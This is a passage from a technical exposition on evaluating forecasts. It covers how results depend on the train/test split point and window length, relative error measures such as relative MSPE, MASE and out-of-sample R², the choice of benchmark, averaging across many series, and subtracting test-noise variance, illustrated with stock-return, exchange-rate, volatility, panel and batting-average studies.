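The results varied widely with the start of the test period. The Treasury bill rate beat the average only in test periods that started before the 1970s. The ratio of companies' book value to their market value did well only for starting dates before 1950 and around 2000. The ratio of dividends to share prices worked for starting dates up to about 1973 and from the late 1990s to about 2002. For starting dates between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, only two of the 21 variables were of any use, and even those failed at some dates. A researcher could therefore support or reject predictability for many of these variables by moving the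 split point.

Kolev and Karapandza describe such patterns as a variable losing or regaining its predictive power at some date. This is slightly misleading because every test period ran to the end of the data. If a variable succeeds in tests that start in 1970 but fails in tests that start in 1975, the difference comes from the years in between, and the variable may have been useless both before and after them.

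They propose two remedies: plotting the result for every split point, or taking the mean or maximum of all the test statistics and simulating how large it would be if the variable were useless. At the 5 percent level, four of the 21 variables pass the mean test and two pass the maximum test. Chance alone would produce about one. The two that pass both are the dividend yield and a measure of how the market prices risky shares relative to safe ones.

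A variable can pass without having given better forecasts. The dividend-to-price ratio passes the mean test, yet at most split points its forecasts had a larger MSPE than the historical average. The statistic allows for the error from estimating an extra coefficient, so it is closer to a test of the population model than of the fitted method, which an investor would have had to use.

Kolev and Karapandza also tested all 21 variables together to account for having tried so many. The p-value was 0.0003 when they averaged over variables and split points, but 0.16 when they took the maximum over both. The result still depends on how the analyst combines the tests, but the analyst can no longer change it by choosing a different split date.

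### What searching does to the false-positive rate

A test at the 5 percent level should find predictability where there is none only 5 percent of the time, provided the analyst chooses the split point without looking at the results. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated what happens if an analyst tries every split point between 10 and 90 percent of the sample and reports the most favourable. They simulated 10,000 long series with no predictability and compared a benchmark with a larger model containing one to five useless predictors.

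| Nominal false-positive rate | Actual rate, one extra predictor | Actual rate, five extra predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 14.8% | 22.0% |
| 10% | 25.8% | 38.0% |

This can happen without a deliberate search. If many researchers each try one split point and journals prefer the successes, the published results are selected as if one researcher had tried many split points and reported only the successes. Later researchers may also copy a split point because it worked for somebody else.

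The distortion is worst towards the end of the sample. When there is no predictability, the smallest p-value is most likely to come from a split point between 80 and 90 percent of the way through. Searching only within that range raises the false-positive rate from 5 percent to above 10 percent.

Part of the reason is how much the test periods overlap. Suppose that the differences between the two methods' squared errors are independent from month to month and have a constant variance. If two test periods with $P_1$ and $P_2$ outcomes both run to the end of the data, and $P_1$ is the larger, the correlation between their average differences is

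$$\sqrt{P_2/P_1}.$$

Moving the split point from 10 to 20 percent of the sample drops only a ninth of the test outcomes, so the two results have a correlation of 0.94. Moving it from 80 to 90 percent drops half of them, and the correlation is 0.71. Late split points therefore give someone searching for a favorable result more nearly independent chances of finding one by luck.

The same formula shows why agreement between split points is weak evidence. For the test periods starting in 1935 and 1950 in the table of stock returns, the correlation is 0.90. If a method wins in both, the second win adds very little evidence, because 732 of the 912 forecasts are the same. One unusual episode late in the data can produce a win at every split point before it.

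Hansen and Timmermann's own example shows how a single episode can affect the results for many split points. They forecast the same stock returns from the default spread, the gap between the interest rates on riskier and safer corporate bonds. Test periods starting after the mid-1970s gave little evidence of predictability, but those that included the early 1970s gave stronger evidence. For starting dates from the early 1950s to the early 1970s, the p-values were consistently below 5 to 10 percent. All of these test periods include the months around the first oil shock, so the low p-values over twenty years of starting dates are not separate confirmations of predictability.

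Hansen and Timmermann correct for the search by comparing the smallest p-value over all the split points with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level. The default spread's smallest p-value was 3.4 percent, which is not significant even at the 10 percent level after the correction. The dividend yield's smallest p-value was below 0.1 percent and remained significant.

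They also tried to improve inflation forecasts with four summary measures of 131 economic series. The smallest p-value across the split points was about 2 percent, and a researcher who began testing after 1979 could easily have reported a success. But this result too fell short of 5 percent significance once they allowed for the search over split points.

### Tests that cover many window sizes

Rossi and Inoue treat the length of the training window in a similar way. Under a rolling scheme, a longer window also delays the first forecast, which shortens the test period. They calculate the usual test statistic for every window between 15 and 85 percent of the sample, then take either the largest or the average. They set the thresholds based on how these summaries behave when the methods are equally accurate. In a two-sided comparison of two models that are not nested, the absolute value of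 a single statistic must exceed 1.96 for 5 percent significance. The largest absolute value across all windows must exceed 2.75, while the average must exceed only 1.74 because an average is less likely to be extreme.

The maximum is better for finding a method that works well at some window length, and the average is better for finding one that works at most of them. Rossi and Inoue also measured the false-positive rates of uncorrected searches in series of 200 observations, at a nominal rate of 5 percent. Searching all windows from 30 to 170 observations gave rates of 17.5 to 25.3 percent, and searching just five window sizes gave more than 13 percent.

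A test that covers many window lengths and corrects for the search can give stronger evidence for a model than the original study, which may have used an unhelpful window. Rossi and Inoue compared two kinds of exchange-rate model with the random walk on monthly data from 1973 to 2008. With a 120-month window, models based on inflation and output beat the random walk for Canada and the United Kingdom, and models based on interest rates beat it for Canada and Italy. The tests over all windows gave considerably more evidence for the models, mostly at short window lengths. This would make sense if the relations between the variables kept changing.

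Some of that extra evidence may be spurious. In simulations that imitated the dividend-to-price ratio, which changes very slowly, Kolev and Karapandza found that Rossi and Inoue's average and maximum tests had false-positive rates of 9.8 and 13.3 percent instead of the intended 5 percent. Their own simulation-based versions had rates of 5.5 and 6.4 percent. Differences between countries' interest rates also change slowly, so tests that use them as predictors may have the same problem, though it also depends on how closely shocks to the predictor and the outcome move together.

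Results can differ across window lengths because the methods' relative accuracy changes with the amount of training data. In the earlier example with $\beta = 0.1$, the more accurate forecast changed at about 100 training observations. Two fitted methods may well be equally accurate at only one training length. To test for this case, Rossi and Inoue use the smallest absolute statistic across window lengths, so they reject equal accuracy only if the statistic is large enough at every window length they consider.

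### Which split points to report

The simplest defence against searching is to fix one split point before computing any test errors. A sensible rule is to train on the shortest period that gives stable coefficients for every method and test on all the remaining data. Hansen and Timmermann's results also favour an early split point. In their simplest case, the expected strength of the evidence for a real predictor is proportional to the square root of the test period's share of the sample, so it is three times as great with a split at 10 percent as with one at 90 percent. But even if the split point is fixed in advance, readers cannot tell from a single split whether the result would hold at a different one.

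A grid of split points lets them see this, provided the analyst chooses the grid in advance and reports all of it. Along with the errors, the report should give each test period's dates and number of outcomes. It also helps to divide the longest test period into separate blocks, such as 1935–49, 1950–75, 1976–99 and 2000–10, and to give each method's MSPE in each. Each outcome then counts once, so a method that wins in three blocks has won on three different sets of outcomes. The blocks are not fully independent, because the training data overlap, but they are much closer to independent than nested test periods are.

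Averaging the MSPE over several split points gives a single number that does not depend on one choice of split point. But if every test period runs to the end of the data, the latest outcomes have the most weight. In the hiring survey, averaging over the three split points gives 6.4 for the no-change method and 5.3 for the running average, which reverses their ranking from the test on all four outcomes. Quarter 5 has a weight of only 8 percent, while quarters 7 and 8 have 36 percent each. Using test periods of the same length for every split point reduces this imbalance. Cerqueira and colleagues did so in their repeated evaluation at random split points, and they cite Leonard Tashman's earlier advice to use several test periods.

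Brooks and colleagues propose to do without a chosen split point. They start forecasting as soon as the data allow the largest model to be estimated, and give the early errors less weight because they come from poorly estimated coefficients. The weighted error is

$$\sum_{t=k}^{T-1} w_t\left(y_{t+1}-\hat y_{t+1|t}\right)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of coefficients in the largest model and the weights $w_t$ add up to 1. In one version the weights are proportional to the number of training observations. Applied to the four forecasts in the hiring survey, this gives weights of 4/22, 5/22, 6/22 and 7/22. The no-change method then has an error of 6.7 and the running average 7.4, so the ranking stays the same but the gap narrows. Other versions let the weights grow with the logarithm of the training length, or make them inversely proportional to the theoretical variance of each forecast error.

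They tested the idea with six kinds of model, including a random walk, an autoregression and several regressions. They generated 10,000 artificial series from each model and counted how often each way of scoring picked the model that had generated the data. With 15 observations from a random walk, weighting by forecast variance picked the right model almost 95 percent of the time. The conventional approach of training on two thirds of the data and testing on the rest picked it about half the time. With 25 observations, the approaches that started testing early usually picked the right model 80 to 90 percent of the time, while the conventional split typically did so less than 70 percent of the time.

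Most of this gain came from starting early. Scoring all the forecasts equally from the earliest possible date did nearly as well as any of the weighting schemes, and with 100 observations even the conventional split was almost as good. Brooks and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that their weights are optimal. The simulations also somewhat favored the approach, since the correct model was always among the candidates and the regressions received the true future values of their predictors. For a series of 30 annual observations, though, starting early is an easy improvement. Weighting also helps a forecaster who will use all the data next time, because it brings the reported error closer to that of a method with a long training period.

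### Whether splitting wastes data

All these approaches leave some outcomes out of the scoring and fit some forecasts to only part of the data. Some econometricians object that an analyst who wants to know which predictors matter should fit the models to all the data. Hirano and Wright (2017) formalize this objection in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty* by considering a forecaster whose predictors are too weak for her to tell from the data which ones belong in the model. She can choose a model by its pseudo out-of-sample error and then re-estimate it on the full sample, or she can use the Akaike information criterion, which measures the fit to the full sample and subtracts a penalty for each coefficient.

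If the coefficients never change, the order of the observations contains no information about them, and the full-sample estimates already use all the information in the data. But pseudo out-of-sample errors depend on the order, because they come from models fitted to the early observations and tested on the late ones. Rearranging the observations could therefore change which model is chosen. Hirano and Wright show that in large samples this dependence only adds noise to the choice of model, and in that sense the procedure is inefficient. In their calculations, with the split point halfway through the sample, choosing the model by the Akaike criterion instead led to more accurate forecasts for most sizes of the true coefficients.

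Hirano and Wright average out this noise in two ways. In the first, bagging, the forecaster draws observations at random from the sample, with replacement, to form a new sample of the same size, and runs the whole selection procedure on it. The forecaster repeats both steps perhaps 100 times and averages the resulting coefficients. The second method simulates the order-dependent noise directly and averages over it, which in large samples never increases the expected squared error. In every case that Hirano and Wright computed, both methods improved forecasts from models chosen by pseudo out-of-sample error, often making them more accurate than forecasts from models chosen by the Akaike criterion.

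This argument is about choosing a model to forecast with, and it does not apply directly to measuring how accurate a method would have been. Hirano and Wright point out that the repaired procedure no longer imitates a forecaster working in real time, because each new sample mixes observations from all dates.

There are also two reasons to accept the loss of efficiency. First, a penalty for extra coefficients does not protect against a researcher who tries fifty predictors one at a time and keeps the best, since all fifty models are the same size. Testing the chosen predictor on outcomes she did not use in the search will usually reveal if it fit only by chance. Second, coefficients do change, and then the order of the observations matters a great deal. In Kolev and Karapandza's full sample, the Treasury bill rate has a $t$-statistic of −1.7, which suggests a modest and uncertain effect. An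 analyst who stopped there would not learn that, in every test period starting after the early 1970s, the rate failed to beat the historical average.

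## Reporting error relative to a benchmark

An MSPE is hard to interpret on its own because it depends on the units of the data and on how hard the period was to forecast. In the hiring survey, the no-change method's raw MSPE is 6.5 squared percentage points, but it becomes 0.00065 if the analyst records the survey figures as fractions. The same method's MSPE also changed with the split point because some periods were harder to forecast than others. Dividing a method's MSPE by a benchmark's MSPE on the same outcomes removes the units and much of the effect of an unusually hard or easy period.

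### Relative MSPE and related measures

The relative MSPE is

$$\text{relative MSPE} = \frac{\text{MSPE of the method}}{\text{MSPE of the benchmark}}.$$

With the no-change method as the benchmark, the running average has a relative MSPE of 8.5/6.5 = 1.31, so its mean squared error is 31 percent larger. (Test noise adds to both MSPEs and pulls the ratio towards 1, which is a reason to subtract it.)

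The square root of the relative MSPE is the ratio of the two root mean squared errors. Economists call this ratio Theil's U, though that name also refers to other formulas. The out-of-sample $R^2$ is 1 minus the relative MSPE. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025), which tests stock-return predictors extracted with ChatGPT, describes it as the proportional reduction in mean squared error. A reader can convert any of these three measures into the others, as two of Meese and Rogoff's results illustrate.

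| Comparison | Ratio of root mean squared errors | Relative MSPE | Out-of-sample $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average against no-change, hiring survey | 1.14 | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| Economic model against random walk, dollar/mark (15.25 against 12.98) | 1.17 | 1.38 | −0.38 |
| Economic model against random walk, yen/mark (16.0 against 19.4) | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

An improvement looks larger when measured in squared errors. The yen/mark model had an 18 percent lower root mean squared error, which is equivalent to a 32 percent lower MSPE. For small improvements, the percentage reduction in MSPE is roughly twice the reduction in root mean squared error.

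The out-of-sample $R^2$ is easy to confuse with the $R^2$ that statistical software usually computes, which uses the mean of the test outcomes as its benchmark. In the hiring survey, that mean is 13.75 and the outcomes' average squared distance from it is 3.19, so the software would give the no-change method an $R^2$ of 1 − 6.5/3.19 = −1.04. A forecaster at quarter 4 could not have used this benchmark, because the next four figures were not yet known.

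The mean absolute scaled error, or MASE, uses absolute errors and takes its denominator from the training data:

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute forecast error in the test period}}{\text{mean absolute one-period change in the training data}}.$$

The hiring survey's first four figures, 8, 11, 10 and 15, changed by an average of 3 points a quarter. Both methods have a mean absolute error of 2 in the test period, so both have a MASE of 0.67. The running average's MSPE is nevertheless 31 percent larger, so a relative MSPE cannot be calculated from a MASE. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of common mistakes, explains that squared errors favour forecasts of the mean and absolute errors favour forecasts of the median.

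A method can have a MASE below 1 and still be less accurate than the no-change forecast on the test outcomes. Here the no-change forecast itself has a MASE of 0.67, because the survey moved less in the test period than in the training data. Conversely, a good twelve-month forecast can have a MASE far above 1, because the denominator measures one-month changes. Using twelve-month changes in the denominator makes the comparison fairer.

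### Choosing the benchmark

A good benchmark is simple enough for anyone to reproduce and accurate enough that beating it means something. These are the usual candidates.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | The latest observation | Exchange rates, share prices, wind speed |
| Historical mean | The average of past observations | Stock-market returns |
| Seasonal repeat | The value from the same season last year | Retail sales, electricity demand |
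| Simple autoregression | A regression on a few past values | Inflation, share-price variance |
| Method now in use | Whatever the organisation already does | Deciding whether to replace it |

If a series is a true random walk, the last value is the best possible forecast, and a method that scores better was lucky. For a seasonal series, this no-change forecast can be a very weak benchmark. Suppose a shop sells 100 units in most months and 200 in December, plus independent random variation with a standard deviation of 10. The no-change forecast misses by about 100 every December and again every January, so its expected squared error averages about 1,867 over the year. Repeating last year's figure for the same month has an expected squared error of 200. Measured against the no-change benchmark, repeating last year's figure therefore has an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 0.89, and any other method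 that captures the December peak will score similarly well.

For returns, *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) notes that researchers have compared forecasts for individual shares with zero, and forecasts for the market index with the historical mean. Zero suits individual shares because their historical means are noisy. If monthly returns have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error is $\sigma^2 + \mu^2$ for a forecast of zero and $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$ for the average of the past $n$ months. Zero is the better forecast until $n$ exceeds $\sigma^2/\mu^2$. That threshold is 225 months, or nearly 19 years, for a share with a mean return of 0.8 percent and a standard deviation of 12 percent. It is under six years for an index with a mean of 0.6 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percent. Forecasts for a single share therefore usually look better when compared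 with its historical mean than with zero.

Two studies that use "the historical mean" may also have different benchmarks. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* averages returns from the start of the sample to the forecast origin. *Electricity Market Predictability* calculates the mean once, from the data before the test period. This can put the benchmark at a disadvantage if the competing methods are updated with new data. In the hiring survey, if an analyst computed the running average at quarter 4 and never updated it, the benchmark forecast would always be 11 and its raw MSPE would rise from 8.5 to 10.75. The no-change method's relative MSPE would fall from 0.76 to 0.60 even though its forecasts had not changed.

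The length of the benchmark's averaging window also affects the relative error. If returns are independent, the formula $\sigma^2 + \sigma^2/n$ gives a 120-month average a relative MSPE of 0.93 against a 12-month average. That is an out-of-sample $R^2$ of 7 percent, far more than studies of monthly stock returns usually report, even though the forecast uses no predictors.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, avoid this by computing the mean over the same 12, 60 or 120 months they use to train the model. Their models forecast the US stock market from up to 12,000 random nonlinear transformations of standard predictors. The test error never fell below that of the historical average. It did fall as they added transformations beyond the number of observations, which could easily be mistaken for evidence that larger models were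 finding a signal.

Guo and colleagues also re-examined a 2024 study in which Kelly and co-authors reported that such models could time the market. Those models had no intercept, and their predictors did not average zero, so the forecasts partly reproduced the historical average return. When Guo and colleagues centred the predictors, the forecasting power disappeared. Comparing the models with a forecast of zero would not have revealed this, because the market's average return is positive and a forecast that tracks it can beat zero without any useful predictor.

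### Forecasting the variance of share prices

Pollok's study of share-price variance shows how much the benchmark and the method of averaging errors can matter. The data cover 1,078 companies that belonged to the S&P 500 at some point between January 1993 and June 2019. For each company and day, he measured share-price variance by summing squared five-minute returns, then forecast the next day's variance.

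Pollok's benchmarks were a moving average of squared daily returns and a stronger one, the heterogeneous autoregressive model (HAR), which regresses a company's variance on its values over the past day, week and month. The models he compared with them included LASSO, a regression that sets many coefficients to zero, using thousands of predictors from all the companies. Another model added three factors common to all companies to the HAR predictors. He also averaged the forecasts from the different models. The table gives each method's error divided by HAR's.

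| Method | Root mean squared error, average company | Root mean squared error, pooled | Mean absolute error, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LASSO | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.08 |
| Moving average | 1.22 | 0.84 | 1.54 |
| Average of forecasts | 2.03 | 1.16 | 3.44 |
| HAR with common factors | 3.28 | 1.61 | 6.02 |

The first column averages the companies' separate root mean squared errors, and no method in it beats HAR. LASSO's error is 6 percent higher than HAR's but 13 percent lower than the moving average's. If Pollok had used only the moving average, the weaker benchmark, he could have reported LASSO as a clear improvement.

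The second column pools every company and day before taking the square root. With pooling, LASSO has a relative MSPE of 0.72 against HAR, and the crude moving average does slightly better than LASSO. But HAR has the lowest mean absolute error on the same pooled forecasts, so a small number of very large misses probably explains most of its poor result. Regressing the pooled outcomes on HAR's forecasts supports this explanation, because the slope is only 0.34, which means HAR's highest forecasts tended to be much too high.

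Pollok prefers the pooled errors because he made a separate forecast for each company and day. They are appropriate if a large miss for one company matters as much as the same miss for another. The first column shows how a method does for a typical company. Pollok's conclusion that HAR is hard to beat unambiguously is fair, although the pooled squared errors alone would have supported a much stronger claim for LASSO.

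Pollok also reports the $R^2$ from regressing outcomes on forecasts as a measure of accuracy. For the average company, the average of forecasts had the highest value, 0.49 against HAR's 0.47, even though its root mean squared error was twice HAR's. Unlike the out-of-sample $R^2$, this $R^2$ does not penalise forecasts for being consistently too high or too variable, because the regression can rescale them.

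Pollok also used the forecasts to trade options, buying those that looked cheap relative to forecast volatility and selling those that looked expensive. The model with common factors had the largest errors, but its portfolios earned an average of 2.06 percent a day, compared with 1.39 percent for HAR. These figures leave out trading costs, which would be substantial for daily option trades. The trades depended only on how the companies ranked, and doubling every forecast would make the MSPE much worse without changing the ranking. A relative MSPE is therefore a poor guide for a user who needs only the ranking.

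### Combining many series

When an analyst forecasts many series, averaging their MSPEs gives the most weight to the series with the largest errors, which may be large only because of the units used. Averaging the ratios to a benchmark's MSPE avoids this, but the kind of average matters. Suppose method A's MSPE is half of method B's on one series and twice B's on another. With B as the benchmark, A's ratios are 0.5 and 2, and their arithmetic mean is 1.25. With A as the benchmark, B's ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their mean is also 1.25, so each method appears to be 25 percent worse than the other.

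The geometric mean is 1 in both cases. For method $j$ and benchmark $b$ on $N$ series, it is

$$\exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\text{MSPE}_{ij}}{\text{MSPE}_{ib}}\right).$$

When relative errors are averaged with a geometric mean, changing the benchmark multiplies every method's score by the same number and does not change the ranking. This is because the logarithm of a ratio is a difference between two logarithms, so the benchmark subtracts the same amount from every method's sum of log errors. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, use the geometric mean partly for this reason when comparing models on 100 forecasting tasks. *Forecast combination based forecast reconciliation* (2021) applies it to MSPE ratios for 525 series.

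One near-perfect result can distort a geometric mean. If a method has a ratio of 0.001 on one series and 1.5 on nine others, its geometric mean is 0.72, even though it did worse than the benchmark on nine of the ten series. Shchur and colleagues limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100. In this example, the limit would raise the geometric mean to 0.91, which would still make the method look better than the benchmark.

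The share of series on which a method beats the benchmark would expose the problem, but it ignores the size of the wins and losses. Some studies report both an average and a count of wins. *DPAL* (2026), on adapting financial forecasting models to new data, gives the geometric mean and counts how often each setting had the lowest error over 120 combinations of dataset, model and horizon. Many of these combinations share a dataset, so they amount to fewer than 120 independent comparisons.

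If all the series have the same units, the analyst can also divide the method's average MSPE by the benchmark's average MSPE. This ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios:

$$\frac{\sum_i \text{MSPE}_{ij}}{\sum_i \text{MSPE}_{ib}} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{\text{MSPE}_{ij}}{\text{MSPE}_{ib}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{\text{MSPE}_{ib}}{\sum_k \text{MSPE}_{kb}}.$$

The ratio of average MSPEs gives the most weight to the series that the benchmark forecasts worst. Suppose the benchmark's MSPEs on four series are 100, 4, 4 and 4, and a challenger's are 80, 5, 5 and 5. The ratio of the averages is 0.85, which favours the challenger. But the average of the ratios is 1.14, their geometric mean is 1.12, and the challenger forecasts only one of the four series better than the benchmark.

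Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2026) report a real case of this in *Forecasting with panel data*. They forecast quarterly house-price growth in 362 US metropolitan areas and monthly inflation in 187 subcategories of the consumer price index, using a rolling window of 60 observations. They compared seven other methods with a benchmark regression fitted to each series separately. These included pooled estimation, which gives every series the same coefficients; weighted averages of the pooled and individual forecasts; and empirical Bayes, which pulls each series' coefficients towards the group average, more strongly when the series seem to behave alike.

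| Method | House prices: ratio of average MSPEs | House prices: areas improved | Consumer prices: ratio of average MSPEs | Consumer prices: series improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.920 | 61% | 0.878 | 44% |
| Pooled and individual combined | 0.920 | 94% | 0.930 | 73% |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.901 | 94% | 0.892 | 98% |

For consumer prices, pooling had the lowest ratio of averages of any method, but it made the forecasts worse for most series. It must have done well on series with large errors, presumably volatile items such as fuel. In tests on individual series, it was significantly more accurate than the benchmark for 35 and significantly less accurate for 60.

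Pesaran and colleagues plot the distribution of the ratios but do not report their average. For pooling, the distribution is wide, with a long tail of series on which it did much worse than the benchmark. More than half of its ratios for consumer prices are above 1, so their arithmetic mean is probably above 1 too. The empirical Bayes ratios cluster just below 1.

The choice between these summaries depends on who will use the forecasts. A central bank that cares about the total squared error over the subcategories could reasonably choose pooling, though its advantage is small. A firm that needs a forecast for one subcategory would do better with empirical Bayes, which never had the highest MSPE of the eight methods, while pooling had the highest on 40 percent of the series.

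The relative MSPE also depended on how unusual the quarters were. For house prices, pooling's ratio was 0.92 over all quarters but 1.16 in quarters when the individual regression's forecast was close to its average over the training window. Errors in a slope coefficient matter little when the predictors are near their usual values, so the individual regressions lose their main disadvantage in such quarters. A test period with few unusual quarters could therefore have reversed the result.

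### When the ratio misleads

A ratio becomes unstable when the benchmark's error is close to zero, which happens often if the analyst divides the errors period by period. In the hiring survey, the running average's errors in quarters 6 and 7 were exactly zero, so the ratio for either quarter is undefined if the running average is the benchmark. Averaging the squared errors within each series before dividing usually solves this, provided the series has more than a few test outcomes.

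Some series are so easy to forecast that even the averaged error is tiny. For example, on a regulated price that rarely changes, the no-change benchmark might have an MSPE of 0.01 and a challenger 0.09. The typical errors, which are the square roots 0.1 and 0.3, may both be harmless, but the ratio of the MSPEs is 9. If the challenger has ratios of 0.8 on nine other series, this series raises its arithmetic mean to 1.62 and its geometric mean to 1.02. Reporting the errors in their original units next to the ratios lets readers see that the loss is unimportant.

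A few extreme periods can dominate the total squared error, as quarter 5 did for the running average in the hiring survey and as some days probably did in Pollok's pooled results. The analyst can report what share of the total comes from the few largest errors and recalculate the ratio without them, while keeping the full result as the main one. Dropping the extremes altogether would be hard to defend if they are the events that users most need to forecast.

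Switching to absolute errors reduces the influence of extreme periods but also changes which forecast is best. The variance of a share price is usually low and occasionally very high, so its median is below its mean. A method that forecasts the mean correctly can therefore have a larger average absolute error than one that is consistently too low. Pollok cites Andrew Patton's proof that error measures chosen because they are less sensitive to extremes can favor the worse forecast.

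Finally, the two MSPEs must cover the same outcomes. Suppose a third method for the hiring survey needs five quarters of training data, so its first forecast is for quarter 6, and its raw MSPE over quarters 6 to 8 is 5. Dividing this by the running average's MSPE of 8.5 over quarters 5 to 8 gives 0.59, an apparent improvement of 41 percent. But the running average's MSPE over quarters 6 to 8 was 3, so the correct ratio is 1.67. An analyst can easily make the same mistake by copying a benchmark's error from an earlier paper instead of recomputing it.

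When there are many methods, few outcomes may have forecasts from all of them. The analyst can instead compare each pair of methods on the outcomes they share, then average the ratios of their errors. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) combines the ratios between pairs of forecasters with a geometric mean. Shchur and colleagues keep every task and assign the benchmark's error to any model that crashes or runs out of time. This counts a failure as a tie with the benchmark, which overrates a model that would have done worse than the benchmark had it finished.

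## Removing the noise in the test outcomes from the error

An analyst who knows the variance of the test noise can subtract it from each method's MSPE before computing the relative MSPE. The corrected errors measure how far the forecasts were from the true level.

### The correction when the noise variance is known

Write an outcome as $y = \mu + \varepsilon$, the true level plus test noise, and call the forecast $\hat y$. The forecast error is then the error against the true level plus the noise:

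$$y - \hat y = (\mu - \hat y) + \varepsilon.$$

Squaring both sides gives

$$(y-\hat y)^2 = (\mu-\hat y)^2 + \varepsilon^2 + 2\varepsilon(\mu-\hat y).$$

If the noise has mean zero, the expected value of $\varepsilon^2$ is the noise variance, $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. If the noise is also uncorrelated with the forecast's error against the true level, the last term has an expected value of zero. That leaves

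$$E(y-\hat y)^2 = E(\mu-\hat y)^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2,$$

so the corrected MSPE is the raw MSPE minus $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. (The Clark-West adjustment also subtracts a term from an MSPE, but that term covers the cost of estimating useless coefficients.)

In the hiring survey, the noise variance can be calculated from sampling theory. The estimate of a proportion $p$ from a random sample of $n$ firms has variance $p(1-p)/n$, which is about 4 squared percentage points for 14 percent and 300 firms. Subtracting 4 from each raw MSPE gives 2.5 for the no-change method and 4.5 for the running average. These are the same errors as before, but calculated without knowing the true levels.

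The match is exact because the last term averages to zero with the invented noise. For the no-change method, the products $\varepsilon(\mu-\hat y)$ in the four quarters are −2, 4, −4 and 2. With real data the match is usually only approximate. The analyst subtracts the variance of the noise, and if the noise were normally distributed, the average of four squared noise values would typically differ from that variance by nearly 3 points. With 400 outcomes the difference would be about 0.3. In a short test period the corrected MSPE can even be negative. When there are many short series, adding up their corrected errors, including the negative ones, is better than setting the negative ones to zero, which would make the total too large on average.

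The subtraction has to come before any square root. The no-change method's root mean squared error falls from 2.55 to 1.58 points, the square root of 2.5. Subtracting the noise's standard deviation of 2 from 2.55 would give 0.55, far too low. Mean absolute errors have no equally simple correction, because the amount that noise adds depends on the size of the error without noise.

### Brown's batting averages

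*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) gives a clear example of the calculation. It uses baseball players' results in the first half of the 2005 Major League season to predict their results in the second half. A batting average is the number of hits $H$ divided by the number of qualifying attempts, or at-bats, $N$. If each player has a constant chance of a hit, his second-half average differs from his ability only through luck, and the number of at-bats determines how large a difference to expect. Brown tested the assumption of a constant chance and found it reasonably accurate over periods of a month or more.

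The variance of a batting average also depends on the player's unknown ability, so Brown first transformed the averages:

$$X = \arcsin\sqrt{\frac{H+1/4}{N+1/2}}.$$

The variance of $X$ is approximately $1/(4N)$, whatever the player's ability. Let $X_{2i}$ be player $i$'s transformed second-half result, $N_{2i}$ his second-half at-bats, and $\delta_i$ the forecast from first-half data. Brown's estimate of the total squared error against true ability is

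$$\widehat{\text{TSE}} = \sum_i (X_{2i}-\delta_i)^2 - \sum_i \frac{1}{4N_{2i}}.$$

The noise variance can differ between outcomes. A player with 11 second-half at-bats, the minimum in the study, contributes 0.023 to the second sum, and one with 200 contributes 0.00125. The second sum is the squared error expected from someone who knew every player's true ability, so the estimate measures how much worse the forecasts were than forecasts made with that knowledge.

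Brown's justification for dropping the cross term applies to most pseudo out-of-sample evaluations. Given the first-half data, the forecasts are fixed, and the noise in the second-half outcomes averages zero whatever the forecasts are. The justification would fail if the forecasts had used second-half data or if the noise in the two halves were correlated.

He also gives a version for ordinary batting averages that subtracts $R(1-R)/N$ for a player with a second-half average of $R$. This removes slightly too little noise, because $R(1-R)$ is on average smaller than the $p(1-p)$ it replaces. The shortfall is 9 percent for a player with 11 at-bats and half a percent for one with 200.

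Brown compared methods by dividing each one's estimated total squared error by that of a naive forecast, which repeats each player's first-half result. This ratio is a corrected relative MSPE with the naive forecast as the benchmark.

### How the correction changes a comparison

Suppose that a method and the benchmark have raw MSPEs of $A$ and $B$ on the same outcomes. Subtracting $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ from both leaves the difference $A-B$ unchanged, and therefore the ranking too. The ratio does change. If $r = A/B$ is the raw relative MSPE and $s = \sigma_\varepsilon^2/B$ is the noise share, dividing the top and bottom by $B$ gives

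$$\frac{A-\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{B-\sigma_\varepsilon^2} = \frac{r-s}{1-s}.$$

With the running average as the benchmark in the hiring survey, $r = 0.765$ and $s = 4/8.5 = 0.471$. These values give a ratio of 0.56, the same as the ratio found earlier from the true levels.

The same formula can be written in terms of the improvement over the benchmark:

$$1 - \frac{r-s}{1-s} = \frac{1-r}{1-s}.$$

The correction divides the percentage improvement by $1-s$, where $s$ is the share of the benchmark's raw MSPE that is noise, so a small raw improvement may become a large one after correction. A raw ratio of 0.95 becomes 0.90 if $s$ is 50 percent, 0.75 if it is 80 percent, and 0.50 if it is 90 percent.

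At high noise shares, however, the corrected ratio is very sensitive to the noise variance that the analyst subtracts, which she usually has to estimate. If the noise share in the last case were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected ratio would be 0.375, and if it were 0.88, 0.58. A share above 0.95 would make the ratio negative.

Nor does it make a comparison more conclusive. For a single outcome, the difference between two methods' squared errors is

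$$(\mu-\hat y_A)^2 - (\mu-\hat y_B)^2 + 2\varepsilon(\hat y_B-\hat y_A).$$

The squared noise has cancelled, but the last term remains. Although it averages to zero over many outcomes, it can favour either method in any one test period, and subtracting a constant from both MSPEs does not remove it.

### An eight-year example

The noise share depends on where the analyst splits the data, so raw ratios can change with the split point even when the methods' real performance does not. Suppose many schools give the same test every year for eight years. Each school's true level stays constant over time, and the levels vary across schools with a variance of 2 around a known overall mean. Each school's yearly score is its true level plus independent noise with a variance of 8.

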